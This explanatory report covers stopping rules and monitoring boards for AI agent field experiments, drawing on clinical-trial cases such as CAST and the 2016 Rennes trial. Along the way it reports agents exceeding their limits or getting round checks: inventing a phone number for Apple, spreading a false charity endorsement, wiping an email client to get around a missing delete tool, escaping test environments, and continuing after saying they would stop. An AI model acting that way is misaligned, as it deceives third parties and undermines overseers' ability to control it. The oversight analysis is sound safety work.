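# Stopping rules for field experiments with AI agents

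## What an AI agent field experiment is and what it means to stop one

A stopping rule is a commitment investigators make before an experiment begins to pause or end it if certain events occur. Medical researchers use such rules in drug trials, often alongside a data monitoring board, an independent group that reviews results as they come in and advises on stopping. Experiments that let AI agents act among the public are much newer. Since 2025, agents have run a small shop in an office (Project Vend) and have raised money for charity and emailed strangers (the AI Village). Not everyone they dealt with had agreed to take part. Whoever sets up such an experiment has to decide what harm to other people should stop it and who has the authority to stop it.

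### Agents and long runs

An AI agent is a language model that has tools and a goal and takes many steps on its own. AI Weirdness' *It's 11:00 pm. Do you know where your AI agent is?* describes it more plainly as a text generator whose output goes straight into another program instead of onto a screen for someone to read. That program might delete a file or buy a sofa on the user's credit card.

A run is one continuous period of an agent's operation under one set-up, and a long run repeats the same loop. Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, describes the loop used in the AI Village. At the start of each session, the model receives a prompt with its identity, its goal, the tools available, recent messages and a file of notes from earlier sessions. It decides what to do next and takes one action at a time, such as a click or a chat message.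 After 40 actions it adds to the notes, and when they get too long it condenses them. The next session starts from the condensed version. Conclusions are more likely than doubts to remain through this process. For example, the notes can keep the line "I checked the document" but lose any record of how thorough the check was.

People stay involved in these experiments to varying degrees. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave agents email accounts, a chat server and their own virtual machines for two weeks in February 2026, and twenty researchers tried to break them. Software activated each agent every 30 minutes to look for anything that needed attention, but the human owners still had to help create the accounts, restart failed jobs and rewrite instructions. One agent, told to check its email and respond when appropriate, kept answering messages it had already answered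 until its owner restricted it to unread ones. The organisers of the AI Village describe intervening less, with perhaps one to four steering messages in a week of 20 running hours.

### The field and the simulation

In a field experiment, the agent acts on real people, organisations or platforms, while in a simulated test it acts on stand-ins. For example, *Business Arena* (2026) is a simulated marketplace that fines agents for trading without the required approvals. One model, MiniMax M2.5, averaged 22.7 violations and $51,750 in fines, but no one lost real money.

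*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on Apple's App Store. An agent built a simple breathing-exercise app and submitted it for review. When Apple's form asked for a phone number, the agent made one up. Apple approved the app. The stakes were small, but the false number went to a real company. That makes Apple a third party, which here means a person or organisation that is affected by a run but has not agreed to take part.

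A simulated test can also start affecting the real world while it is running. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) audits 22 incident reports from 2025 and 2026, some involving agents that reached real companies from a test environment meant to prevent this. In 20 of the 22, the environment let the out-of-bounds action take effect. A simulated test with an internet connection may therefore need a stopping rule too.

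### Three kinds of harm

Suppose an agent answers the email of a small bicycle shop. A customer asks whether a used frame has ever cracked. The agent has no record either way but says it has not, and she buys the frame relying on that false statement. Another customer needs a repair by Friday for a race, and the agent guarantees it although the only mechanic is away until Monday, so the shop cannot keep the promise. A cycling club has left a deposit for twelve helmets, and when a stranger writes in posing as the supplier, the agent sends him the club's money.

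This report uses words like "promise" and "lie" to describe a message and its effect on the reader, not what goes on inside the model. Shapira and colleagues use much the same convention. One of their agents, Ash, said more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but kept replying to each new person who addressed it.

These harms differ in how easily an investigator can stop them. Lost money is the easiest to count, and the investigator can cap it in advance by limiting what the agent can spend. A false statement looks like any other message until someone checks it. A promise does its damage on the day it falls due, so shutting the agent down on Thursday doesn't help the customer who expects her bicycle on Friday.

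### Correcting, removing a tool, pausing, terminating

The mildest response is to correct the agent and let it continue. Whether the correction lasts depends on whether the agent records it in its notes. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent named Mira said it would stop complying with one researcher's file requests, but Shapira and colleagues found no lasting record of the new policy in its memory files.

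Taking away a tool is firmer and suits a harm that occurs through one channel, such as payments, but it can backfire. Ash had no tool for deleting an email. When a researcher pressed it to delete one anyway, it looked for other ways and ended up resetting its whole local email client, to its owner's detriment. An agent that can run any command on its machine has many ways to work around a missing tool.

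A pause is a temporary halt with stated conditions for resuming. Somebody still has to answer incoming messages during a pause. Termination is the permanent end of a run, and it includes settling what the run leaves unfinished, such as a helmet deposit, a repair due on Friday, or a customer who still believes a frame is sound.

Some deployed systems combine several of these steps. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026) describes an AI coach for people in therapy, with a second language model that reads every conversation as it happens. Mild concern leads to a check-in with the client. If there are signs of serious danger, the system pauses the conversation and alerts the therapist, who can switch the coach off for that client or for all of their clients.

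### Triggers, thresholds, authority and delay

A trigger is the kind of event or measurement that a stopping rule covers, and a threshold is the number, size or severity at which the trigger takes effect. *Development and validation of a voice-based conversational artificial intelligence coaching agent* (Back, Choi and Youn, 2026) gives an unusually complete example for a trial of an AI voice coach with 86 elite athletes. One trigger is a level 3 alert, the most severe distress alert the software can raise. The threshold for suspending the trial is two such alerts across all participants, and the threshold for a suicide attempt is one.

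Drug trials often set the threshold as a share of participants. The fentanyl pilot in *Rapid intravenous symptom-inhibiting fentanyl induction (SIFI)* pauses if 5 of the first 10 people, or 10 of the first 20, have drug-related adverse events that need intervention. A Kenyan trial, *World Health Organization–Recommended Periodic Presumptive Treatment Versus Doxycycline Post-Exposure Prophylaxis*, ends early if serious adverse events related to either intervention exceed 2% and are significantly above the rate under standard care in two consecutive six-monthly analyses.

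Stopping authority is the power to pause or end the run, and it can belong to a person, a group or an automatic system. It can also be divided. In the athletes' trial, the principal investigator must suspend sessions on the day the condition is discovered and notify the university's ethics board within 24 hours, but only the board can approve resuming. If the board refuses, the trial ends. Stopping authority doesn't require a set threshold. *Resilient Together Dyadic Intervention for Persons With Dementia and Their Partners* describes a trial with no specified stopping rule, but with an independent safety officer who can judge reported harms at any point.

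Detection delay is the time between a harmful act and the moment someone able to stop the run learns of it. It depends largely on the review schedule. For the mental health chatbot in *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance*, two researchers read transcripts twice a week, so a bad reply that the automatic checks missed could go unnoticed for three or four days. Even frequent checks can miss problems. Kapoor and colleagues checked on their agent daily but found the invented phone number only in a later review of the logs. Part of the difficulty is the volume of output, which *Transect* (2026) puts at millions and sometimes billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) for long agent evaluations.

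It also matters whether a monitor can act on what it finds. Bouke treats a run as a series of attempts, each with a chance *e* that the agent oversteps its limits, *g* that it stops safely by itself and *d* that an outside monitor ends the run. If the task cannot be completed within the limits, the chances stay constant and the attempts never run out, the probability that the agent eventually oversteps is

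*e* / (*e* + *g* + *d*).

If *e*, the chance that the agent oversteps on a given attempt, is 1% and the agent never stops by itself, then without a monitor it is certain to overstep eventually. A monitor with a 4% chance per attempt of ending the run (*d* = 4%) lowers the probability of overstepping to one in five. A monitor that only records leaves *d* at zero, so it does not lower that probability, however good its records are.

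### Why the rule comes first

Investigators want their runs to continue, usually for good reasons. Huang (2019), in *Clinical Trial Ethics and Interim Monitoring*, describes the basic dilemma of trials: everyone benefits from the information, but only the participants bear the risk. With agents, the desire to continue is probably stronger, because investigators are often studying misbehaviour and so have some reason to let it happen. The AI Village's organisers avoid intervening because they want to see how agents act on their own. The *Agents of Chaos* team needed only one concrete failure to demonstrate a vulnerability.

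Harm is also easy to explain away afterwards. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that their own instructions, which told the agent they would judge it on avoidable requests for help, may have encouraged it to invent the phone number. They also say that classing a crash as an infrastructure fault was a judgment call. Both readings are plausible, but so is a similar reading of almost any harmful act. If the classification decides whether the run continues, people who want it to continue should not settle the categories after the event. Benchmark researchers face a scientific version of this problem. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) froze its stopping rules before any new outcomes came in, to prevent changes to the tested intervention after its results were known.

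A decision that a tired team makes at midnight is also hard for outsiders to check. If there is a written threshold, they can compare the log with it. In medical research, the monitoring plan must appear in the protocol and the ethics board must approve it, as Morain, O'Rourke and colleagues explain in *Data and Safety Monitoring*. A protocol checklist reproduced in *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026) has items for the stopping guidelines and for who makes the final decision to terminate.

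A stopping rule needs careful thresholds because an overly sensitive one produces false alarms, which are pauses triggered even though the agent's true rate of harm was acceptable. Someone should also be free to stop the run on unlisted grounds, since nobody can list every harm in advance. Neither problem is a reason to have no rule, because a team that must stop in some cases can still choose to stop in others.

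### Where drug trials and agent runs part ways

Agent field experiments differ from clinical trials first in consent. A trial participant has read about the risks and can walk out, but a stranger who gets an email from an agent may not know there is an experiment to leave. Harms and benefits also have to be weighed differently. Trials generally stop early for safety when harms clearly outweigh potential benefits, according to Rethinking Clinical Trials, a guide to trials in ordinary care. The customer with the bad bicycle frame was never going to benefit from the research, so a threshold borrowed from medicine is likely to be too lenient.

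Drug investigators usually know roughly what to look for. In *Perioperative hydrocortisone for modulating stress and inflammation after microvascular decompression*, the board compares adverse events with the risks anticipated in the protocol, and investigators grade the events on a standard scale where it applies. Nothing comparable exists for agents. The review *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* found no study that defined an adverse event even for mental health chatbots, a much narrower product.

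Numerical stopping rules are also hard to apply to agent studies. The "five of the first ten" rule needs a list of participants, and the 2% rule needs a comparison group. An agent study typically consists of one run, and the investigators may not know how many people it has affected. Trials in everyday care have a milder form of this problem. Duke Clinical Research Institute's *Early Stopping in Pragmatic Clinical Trials* warns that their monitoring committees may lack the data they need to decide whether to stop.

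The hydrocortisone trial's board meets every two months, though serious events must be reported to it within 24 hours. The board in *Expanding rural access to chronic pain care through nurse care management* meets every six months once the first 30 participants have finished. An agent once sent AI Weirdness's author six emails within a minute. At that pace, an agent would send about 8,600 in a day, so a board that meets on a medical trial's schedule could review any damage but hardly prevent it.

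Finally, one false entry in an agent's memory can affect everyone the agent writes to, whereas a dose of a drug harms only the patient who takes it. Kozobarich reports that agents in the AI Village recorded a charity's polite rejection as an endorsement and later told prospective partners that the charity used their tool to check more than 100 million people. But unlike a drug, which keeps acting for some time after the last dose, an agent stops sending new messages as soon as its access is cut.

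### What published agent studies have in place

A search of AI agent field studies published up to December 2026 found none with an independent monitoring board or a written stopping rule for harm to third parties. Teams may have such rules in internal documents, which the search did not cover.

The survey by Kapoor and colleagues supports the same conclusion. In five of the ten agent studies they describe, people only set things up, and in two they monitored the run, though most of the ten involved writing software or playing a game and had few outsiders to harm. Kapoor and colleagues make six recommendations for future studies, including real-time monitoring, for instance by a second agent that flags anomalies, but they do not recommend a stopping rule or a board. The safeguards in their own run were an isolated machine, daily checks and human approval before the app's release. *Agents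 of Chaos* describes its infrastructure, procedure and ethics at length but mentions neither a stopping rule nor a board.

Studies in which people knowingly talk to an AI do better. In *Closing the empirical loop* (2025), AI agents designed and analysed psychology experiments. The researchers had ethics approval, launched the first study, with 288 participants, by hand, and had two experimenters monitor data collection throughout. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues had a supervising physician watch every chat between a patient and Google's system AMIE. They set four criteria in advance for stopping a chat: a risk of harm to self or others, marked distress over the AI, potential clinical harm in the supervisor's judgement, or the patient's request. No supervisor had to stop any of the 100 chats.

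The athletes' trial has the most complete stopping rule of all but no independent committee. Back and colleagues give their reasons: one centre, a small sample, four weeks of a non-invasive intervention, no interim test of whether the intervention works, and an ethics board that already has authority over the trial. The last reason matters most. An agent that writes to strangers from a company's server may have no such board overseeing it, which leaves the decision to stop it with the people running the experiment.

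## How a monitoring board stopped the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats would save the lives of people who had survived a heart attack. It began enrolling patients in June 1987 at clinics in the United States, Canada and Sweden. In April 1989 its data monitoring board recommended withdrawing two of the three drugs because patients taking them were dying more than twice as often as patients on placebo. The board had a written threshold for harm before the first patient enrolled, but it still had to judge whether the data were complete enough to act on.

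### Why doctors expected the drugs to work

After a heart attack, some people have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Patients with more of these beats die at about four times the rate of other patients, according to DeMets, Furberg and Friedman (2006), in *Data Monitoring in Clinical Trials*. Three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed the extra beats well, so it seemed they would prevent deaths. Doctors increasingly prescribed encainide and flecainide during the 1980s, although earlier trials of such drugs had not shown fewer deaths.

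The weak point in the reasoning was the assumption that suppressing extra heartbeats would prevent deaths. Severe heart damage might cause both the extra beats and a higher risk of heart failure, in which case suppressing the beats would not remove the danger. Only a trial that counted deaths could test the assumption.

The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government research agency, sponsored the trial. Each patient first took one or more of the drugs openly, in random order, until one cut the extra heartbeats by at least 80%. Patients whom no drug helped, or who could not tolerate the drugs, did not enter the second phase. The trial randomly assigned the others to continue on the drug that had worked or to take a matching placebo. *Preliminary report* (1989) states that 2,309 people had entered the first phase by 30 March 1989, and 1,727 of them had gone on to the random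 comparison. Everyone in that comparison had therefore already responded well to a drug, at least on a heart monitor.

### What the board saw at each review

The board first met in March 1987, three months before enrolment began. The investigators planned to randomise 4,400 patients and use a one-sided test, at the 5% level, of whether the drugs reduced deaths from arrhythmia. They did not aim to prove harm, and they thought a board was unlikely to let a trial run long enough to prove it. The board halved the level to 2.5%, so that a finding of benefit would need stronger evidence, and added a matching threshold for harm. It called this threshold advisory because the members wanted to remain free to use their own judgement.

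In January 1988, before any results came in, the board decided to read its reports with the arms labelled only by code, in the hope of staying objective, though it could break the code whenever it needed to. In September it saw 3 sudden deaths among 576 patients on "Drug X", which was the placebo, and 19 among 571 on "Drug Y". Nearly everyone expected the drugs to help, so the board probably took these figures as a sign that they did. It left the code unbroken because 22 deaths were only about 5% of the number it expected by the end, and because the trial was meant to study long-term use.

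The trial's coordinating centre kept its own monthly tally, and in late January 1989 it warned the institute that the gap had widened. The board learned the code identifying the treatment groups in a conference call on 2 March. Before deciding, it asked staff to verify the treatment codes and search the clinics for deaths that had not yet reached the database. It had the results when it met on 16 and 17 April. The combined count for all three drugs had crossed the threshold for harm, and most of the deaths were among patients on encainide, flecainide or their matching placebos. The board recommended dropping encainide and flecainide and keeping moricizine, which had few deaths and a slight trend in its favour.

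The institute heard the same day, and the investigators heard the next day. Drug regulators in all three countries were told immediately, and the public soon afterwards, because many people outside the trial were taking the drugs.

| Data | Outcome | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1988, as first reported (all three drugs) | Sudden deaths | 19 of 571 | 3 of 576 |
| September 1988, with late reports added | Sudden deaths | 22 | 10 |
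| 1989 preliminary report (encainide and flecainide) | Deaths and cardiac arrests from arrhythmia | 33 of 730 | 9 of 725 |
| 1989 preliminary report | Deaths from any cause | 56 of 730 | 22 of 725 |
| 1991 final report (encainide and flecainide) | Deaths and cardiac arrests from arrhythmia | 43 of 755 | 16 of 743 |
| 1991 final report | All deaths and cardiac arrests | 63 of 755 | 26 of 743 |

In the breakdown that DeMets and colleagues reprint, the final count of 63 patients on the drugs includes 56 who died and seven who had a cardiac arrest but were resuscitated. The 26 on placebo include 25 who died and one who was resuscitated. Journal Watch, a digest of medical research, describes all 63 and 26 as deaths.

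In September, the count of 19 deaths on the drugs against 3 on placebo would have crossed the board's advisory threshold for harm. But the clinics had yet to report three more deaths on the drugs and seven more on placebo, and the corrected count of 22 against 10 would not have crossed it. Stopping the trial then would have been the right decision, even though the corrected count was weaker evidence of harm.

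The final report, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), found no difference between the arms in fainting, heart failure or other non-fatal events, so these gave no warning of the extra deaths. The report could not explain how the drugs had caused those deaths.

The trial of moricizine continued, but some patients now received a placebo during their first two weeks. In the original first phase every patient had taken an active drug, so when deaths in that phase seemed high, nobody could tell whether the drugs were responsible. By April 1991, 12 patients on moricizine and 3 on placebo had died suddenly in their first two weeks. By July the counts were 15 and 3, and the chance of the main study ever showing a benefit had fallen below 10%. The board recommended stopping moricizine too.

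### How a monitoring board works

The board advised the institute, which, as sponsor, had the authority to stop the trial. This division is normal in medicine and goes back to 1967, when an advisory group told the National Heart Institute that large trials needed oversight by senior outside experts.

The US Food and Drug Administration's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) describes current practice. It revises guidance from 2006 and is still a draft, as Advarra's *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document* notes. The sponsor or a steering committee usually appoints the board. Most members are clinicians who know the disease or people who know how trials run, and at least one should be a biostatistician. A trial with unusually high risks may also need an ethicist.

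Board members should have no ongoing financial relationship with the sponsor or its direct competitors, apart from their fee for serving, and no other role in the trial. The FDA also advises against appointing people with strong views on the treatment. If applied too strictly, these rules would exclude the researchers who know the treatment best, and the FDA accepts that some past contact with the sponsor is hard to avoid.

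The board works from a written charter that sets its purpose and the recommendations it may make. The charter also covers how often the board meets, how many members must be present, which analyses they will see and who else may see them. The FDA wants everyone to agree to the charter before the first interim analysis, and ideally before the first patient enrols.

A typical board meeting has an open part and a closed part. Investigators and the sponsor can attend the open part, which covers topics such as recruitment and late paperwork. In the closed part, only the board members and the statistician who prepared the analysis discuss results by treatment group. Investigators are excluded because knowing which arm is ahead might change how they run the trial, such as which patients they enrol.

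Hiding the groups' identities from the board itself is more questionable. Writing about an earlier heart trial in the volume by DeMets and colleagues, Paul Canner argues against it because members can miss a pattern when they do not know which group took the drug. The CAST board's reading of "Drug X" in September 1988 supports his argument.

After the closed session, the board can recommend continuing, changing, suspending or ending the trial. The sponsor decides and may reject the advice, but it must investigate whether a safety finding needs reporting to FDA, and FDA asks to be told of every safety recommendation. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) standard divides the roles in the same way. Under its definition, quoted in ACRP's *Independent Data Monitoring Committee (IDMC)*, the board assesses progress, safety and key results at intervals and makes recommendations to the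 sponsor. The latest version of the standard took effect in the European Union in July 2025, and a second annex follows on 15 January 2027, according to the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026).

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) may soon require fewer monitoring boards than it does under its present policy, which dates from 1998. According to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, the NIH proposed on 2 November 2026 to drop the automatic requirement for a board in late-stage (phase 3) and multi-site trials, and to require a monitoring plan matched to the risk in all the clinical research it supports. Comments are open until 6 January 2027. The NIH's nursing research institute already matches oversight to risk. Under its policy (NINR, 2026), a lead investigator may be the only monitor if the study has a single site, minimal risk and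 no vulnerable participants, but a multi-site trial must have a board.

### Why repeated looks raise the false alarm rate

A board that reviews results several times has several chances to be misled. Statisticians divide the difference between the drug and placebo groups by its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference, to get a number called *z*. If the drug and placebo are equally safe, a single test has a 5% chance of giving a *z* above 1.96 or below −1.96.

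If the board looks five times, at equal intervals, and stops whenever *z* passes 1.96, the probability of at least one false alarm rises to about 14%. Each look includes all the earlier patients, so the results are correlated and the probability is lower than the roughly 23% (1 − 0.95⁵) it would be if each look used entirely new patients.

The committee for the Coronary Drug Project, the earlier trial that Canner describes, came close to making this mistake. In the first 30 months, the z-score for clofibrate against placebo passed 1.96 in the drug's favour three times. The committee let the trial continue, and by the end 25.5% of patients on clofibrate had died, compared with 25.4% on placebo.

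The usual remedy is to require a larger *z* at the interim looks. Three common versions, named after the statisticians who proposed them, require these values for five equally spaced looks and an overall error of about 5%:

| Look | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming | Haybittle–Peto |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2.41 | 4.56 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.41 | 3.23 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 2.63 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 2.41 | 2.28 | 3.00 |
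| 5 | 2.41 | 2.04 | 1.96 |

Pocock's boundary is the same at every look, which makes it fairly easy to stop early but requires a stricter test at the end. O'Brien and Fleming's boundary at look *k* is 2.04 × √(5/*k*). A drug with no effect would cross it at the first look in about one in 200,000 trials. By the last look, the boundary is close to the ordinary 1.96. Haybittle–Peto is the simplest. It uses 3 at every interim look and the ordinary test at the end, and its total error is slightly above 5%.

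CAST used a more flexible method, in which the boundary depends on the share of expected deaths that have occurred, so the board doesn't have to fix the number of looks in advance. The table is still a rough guide to the September 1988 figures. A simple comparison of 19 deaths with 3 gives a *z* of about 3.5, which is above the first Pocock and Haybittle–Peto values but below the O'Brien–Fleming value. With the late reports added, *z* drops to about 2.2 and crosses none of these boundaries, which account for chance and repeated looks but not for unreported deaths.

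### Why harm usually needs less proof than benefit

CAST began with equal thresholds for benefit and harm, but the board switched to unequal ones for moricizine. The FDA considers it usually appropriate to stop for harm on less evidence than for benefit. This is because wrongly declaring a benefit may lead doctors to give a useless drug to a great many people, whereas wrongly declaring harm deprives patients of a treatment that might have helped them but spares them the risks of an unproven drug. Doctors also have no reason to prescribe a drug that does nothing, so a board seldom needs to establish whether a failing drug is dangerous or merely useless.

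The Coronary Drug Project used this reasoning when it dropped low-dose oestrogen in March 1973. By February, 19.9% of the men on oestrogen had died, against 18.8% on placebo, a difference that could easily have been chance. The committee asked whether oestrogen could still finish significantly ahead. It calculated that this would require no more than 1.5% of the surviving men on oestrogen to die in the rest of the trial, against 6.4% of those on placebo, which nobody thought likely. The oestrogen group also had more blood clots and somewhat more cancer deaths.

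The argument is weaker when a treatment is already in wide use. The Women's Health Initiative tested hormone therapy that many women were taking in the belief that it prevented heart disease. The Duke Clinical Research Institute recounts that the trial's board waited until the evidence of harm was very strong, because weaker evidence might not have persuaded doctors to change what they prescribed. The board might have stopped sooner if the drug had not yet been on the market. CAST's board had the same problem with encainide and flecainide. Waiting for conclusive proof protects future patients but puts the people in the trial at greater risk, though they at least agreed to take part in research.

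### The case for letting a trial run

One main objection to early stopping is that it exaggerates effects. A trial that stops when the difference between groups crosses a set threshold is more likely to stop when chance has made that difference look large. The CAST figures are consistent with this. In the preliminary report, patients on encainide or flecainide were 3.6 times as likely as those on placebo to die or have a cardiac arrest from arrhythmia. The ratio fell to about 2.6 once all the outstanding reports were in.

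The other objection is that stopping loses knowledge. In the Coronary Drug Project, niacin showed no effect on deaths by the planned end of the trial. A follow-up nine years later found that 52.0% of the niacin group had died, against 58.2% of the placebo group. A shorter trial with no follow-up would have missed this difference.

Both objections apply more strongly to stopping a trial for benefit than for harm. Doctors weighing a useful drug against its side effects and price need to know how much it helps, and an inflated estimate can mislead them. In CAST the exact size of the effect hardly mattered, since no doctor would prescribe encainide to these patients whether it multiplied the risk by 2.6 or by 3.6. A strict early stopping boundary also makes it rare for a brief run of chance results to end a trial.

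Ending one treatment need not end the research. The CAST investigators learned about the danger of the first two weeks only because they redesigned the study after dropping two drugs. The Coronary Drug Project moved patients from its three abandoned treatments into a trial of aspirin, whose results were promising enough to justify further trials. Investigators can also keep following people after treatment stops. The objection that stopping loses knowledge is strongest where a trial is the only practical way to learn something and continuing it exposes people to little risk.

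### What carries over to AI agents

An agent experiment could have a monitoring board as independent as CAST's. Before anyone enrolled, the CAST board added a threshold for harm that the investigators had left out. FDA regulations require a monitoring board only for emergency research in which an ethics board allows investigators to enrol people without their consent. This rule gives agent researchers a further reason to appoint one, because the strangers an agent emails have not consented either.

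A charter also transfers easily to agent experiments, provided it names people who can respond within hours. Scheduled reviews need more adjustment. In CAST, about eleven weeks passed between the coordinating centre's warning and the board's recommendation, and patients kept taking the drugs while staff checked the codes and searched for missing deaths. A team can usually pause an agent first and check afterwards. For short trials, FDA suggests pausing for a review before each dose increase. The equivalent for an agent would be a review before it receives a larger budget or a new tool.

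Field experiments with agents mostly have no equivalent of the trial's placebo group, though they often need one less. Heart attack survivors sometimes die suddenly without taking any drug, so only a placebo group could show that encainide was killing people. When an agent tells a customer something false, the log shows who sent the message. FDA similarly distinguishes rare reactions, which a single case may be enough to attribute to a drug, from common events such as heart attacks in older people, which require a comparison of rates. Many harms by agents can also be attributed from a single case, so a stopping rule can respond to one. A comparison is still needed to find out whether an agent makes more false promises than a human shop assistant would.

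The boundaries in the table are the hardest part to apply to AI agents. They assume many patients, each of whom adds independent evidence. If one wrong entry in an agent's notes leads to fifty false emails, those emails are closer to one event than to fifty, and treating them as independent will greatly overstate the evidence about how often the agent goes wrong. However, the fifty recipients still count as fifty people harmed. A stopping rule for agents therefore has to track both the number of separate errors and the number of people harmed, continuously rather than at five planned meetings.

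## How the 2016 Rennes drug trial went on after its first casualty

CAST's board had more than a thousand patients to compare and could wait for deaths to accumulate. First tests of a new drug in people usually involve small groups of healthy volunteers, so one serious reaction may be the only warning before others are harmed. In January 2016, at a research centre in Rennes, France, a volunteer taking an experimental drug called BIA 10-2474 went to hospital on a Sunday evening. The next morning, staff gave the seven other people in his group their next dose. The first volunteer died a week after going to hospital, and four of the others developed serious neurological disorders.

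The French health minister ordered an inquiry that week. Two government inspectors, d'Autume and Duhamel (2016), reconstructed the events from staff testimony and medical files in *Enquete sur des incidents graves survenus dans le cadre de la realisation*.

### The drug and the dose group

BIA 10-2474 blocks an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a substance the body makes that resembles the active compounds in cannabis. Its Portuguese developer, Bial, hoped it would treat pain, anxiety and many other conditions, and hired the French company Biotrial to run the trial. The volunteers were healthy, so they could expect payment but no medical benefit.

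The trial began in July 2015 with eight groups of eight people, who each took a single dose, from 0.25 mg in the first group to 100 mg in the last. In every group six people took the drug and two took a placebo. From October, new groups of eight took a dose every day for ten days, first 2.5 mg, then 5, 10 and 20 mg. No one in these groups had a serious reaction. The fifth group started on 50 mg a day on 6 January 2016.

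Until then the daily dose had doubled from group to group, but this time it rose two and a half times, from 20 mg to 50 mg. The companies thought this was safe because the drug had built up in the body by a factor of about 1.7 at 10 mg a day. By the same factor, 50 mg a day would be roughly equivalent to a single dose of 85 mg, and volunteers had already tolerated a single dose of 100 mg. But the companies were assuming that the build-up would be no greater at higher doses, and they did not yet have the blood measurements from the 20 mg group. Experts advising the French medicines regulator later suspected that the drug accumulated to toxic levels above about 40 mg. Bial disagreed, and the inspectors could not settle the question, but they concluded that the companies should have raised the dose more cautiously, since less than 10 mg a day was probably enough to block the enzyme completely.

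### From Sunday evening to Monday afternoon

The volunteer first felt unwell on the morning of Sunday 10 January, his fifth day on the drug. The symptoms seemed minor and passed, and the inspectors did not fault his care up to that evening.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Sunday, about 18:30 | Other volunteers alert staff to the man's condition after he wakes from a nap |
| 20:23 | Biotrial's on-call investigator asks for his transfer to the university hospital |
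| 20:40 | The investigator tells the doctor who will give Monday's doses about the transfer |
| Monday, 05:12 | The man scores 14 out of 15 on the Glasgow scale, a measure of consciousness |
| 07:30 | The hospital calls its neurology resident back to him |
| From 08:00 | The seven other volunteers receive their sixth dose |
| About 09:00 | A Biotrial doctor phones the hospital for news |
| 09:56 | The man's Glasgow score is down to 8 |
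| Early afternoon | At the hospital's request, Biotrial checks whether he was taking the drug or the placebo |
| Later that afternoon | Bial and Biotrial suspend dosing |

Five of the seven other volunteers in the group were on the drug, and all five went into hospital between 13 and 15 January. Four had serious neurological disorders and the fifth had no symptoms. They had already taken five doses by Monday morning, so withholding the sixth might not have prevented the harm.

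### What the staff knew at eight o'clock

In its letter to the hospital on Sunday evening, Biotrial mentioned a possible link between the man's condition and the drug. A hospital doctor suggested sending him back if his scan was normal, but Biotrial's night doctor refused because the centre could not monitor him properly. The night doctor passed this on to a colleague at 07:55, five minutes before dosing began. Nobody had phoned the hospital to ask how he was. Staff told the inspectors that they had expected him to come back, that the hospital had not called them and that the question had not occurred to anyone.

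Several people could have prevented the sixth dose. The protocol allowed the investigator or the sponsor to stop a group or the whole trial at any time. The on-call investigator could have left instructions on Sunday night to hold the doses, and the doctor giving them could have waited for news. The volunteers could have refused, but staff told them nothing about the man's condition before dosing. The consent form had promised them any significant new information.

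CenterWatch's *Biotrial contests Marisol Touraine’s statement, disagrees with IGAS* reports that Biotrial publicly disputed the inquiry's conclusions. In its reply to the inspectors, Biotrial argued that no rule required it to ask the hospital for news and that the hospital's doctors had a duty to keep it informed. It also said there was no significant new medical information at 08:00, because the man's decline became apparent only after 09:00. The recorded Glasgow scores are compatible with this timing. But a call before dosing would have revealed that he had not improved overnight and that the hospital had called the neurology resident back. d'Autume and Duhamel blame Biotrial for not asking.

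But Biotrial already knew enough on Sunday evening to justify waiting. A healthy man had gone to hospital with alarming signs that the drug might have caused. If the protocol had required a pause in that situation, the seven others would not have been given another dose, even if nobody had phoned the hospital.

### What the protocol said about stopping

The protocol used "severe" and "serious" to mean different things. A severe event prevents someone from carrying on their usual activities and requires treatment. A serious event kills, threatens life, causes lasting disability or puts someone in hospital. The words are easy to confuse. D'Autume and Duhamel's interim *Note d'etape* (2016) described one of the protocol's thresholds as applying to serious events, whereas their final report described it as applying to severe ones.

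The protocol ruled out a higher dose for the next group if four people in a group of eight had severe drug-related events of the same kind, or if six had abnormal laboratory results, vital signs or heart tracings. Only six people in each group took the drug, so two-thirds of them had to fall ill to meet the first threshold, and all six had to be affected to meet the others. The protocol did not say when to stop dosing within a group, or what to do after a serious event. The inspectors also found nothing on this situation in Biotrial's many written procedures.

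The protocol described its thresholds as a minimum and left the companies free to stop the trial on other grounds, but on Monday morning no one thought to do so. The inspectors also objected to leaving such decisions to companies that have to weigh safety against their business interests.

The protocol nevertheless complied with the regulations. The French medicines regulator and an ethics committee had approved it without commenting on the planned dose increases. The inspectors found stricter protocols in some comparable trials. These suspended dose increases when a third of a group had severe events or, in at least one trial of a similar drug, after a serious event.

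### The European guideline of 2017

The European Medicines Agency then revised its advice on first trials in humans, taking into account lessons from the French accident, according to Pink Sheet's *EMA First-In-Human Trial Proposals Focus On Dosing, Non-Clinical Data, Study Design*. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks for first-in-human and early* (2017) took effect in February 2018. It calls for "unambiguous stopping rules which result in an immediate stop to dosing". In trials with healthy volunteers, these must cover at least two situations:

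- "a 'serious' adverse reaction" in one subject
- "'severe' non-serious adverse reactions" in "two subjects in the same cohort", meaning the same dose group, whether or not the reactions affect the same part of the body

For both criteria, the drug need only be "at least, possibly" the cause. The Rennes volunteer met the first criterion on Sunday evening, when Biotrial sent him to hospital and acknowledged a possible link. The sponsor must also tell participants about a serious reaction before their next dose.

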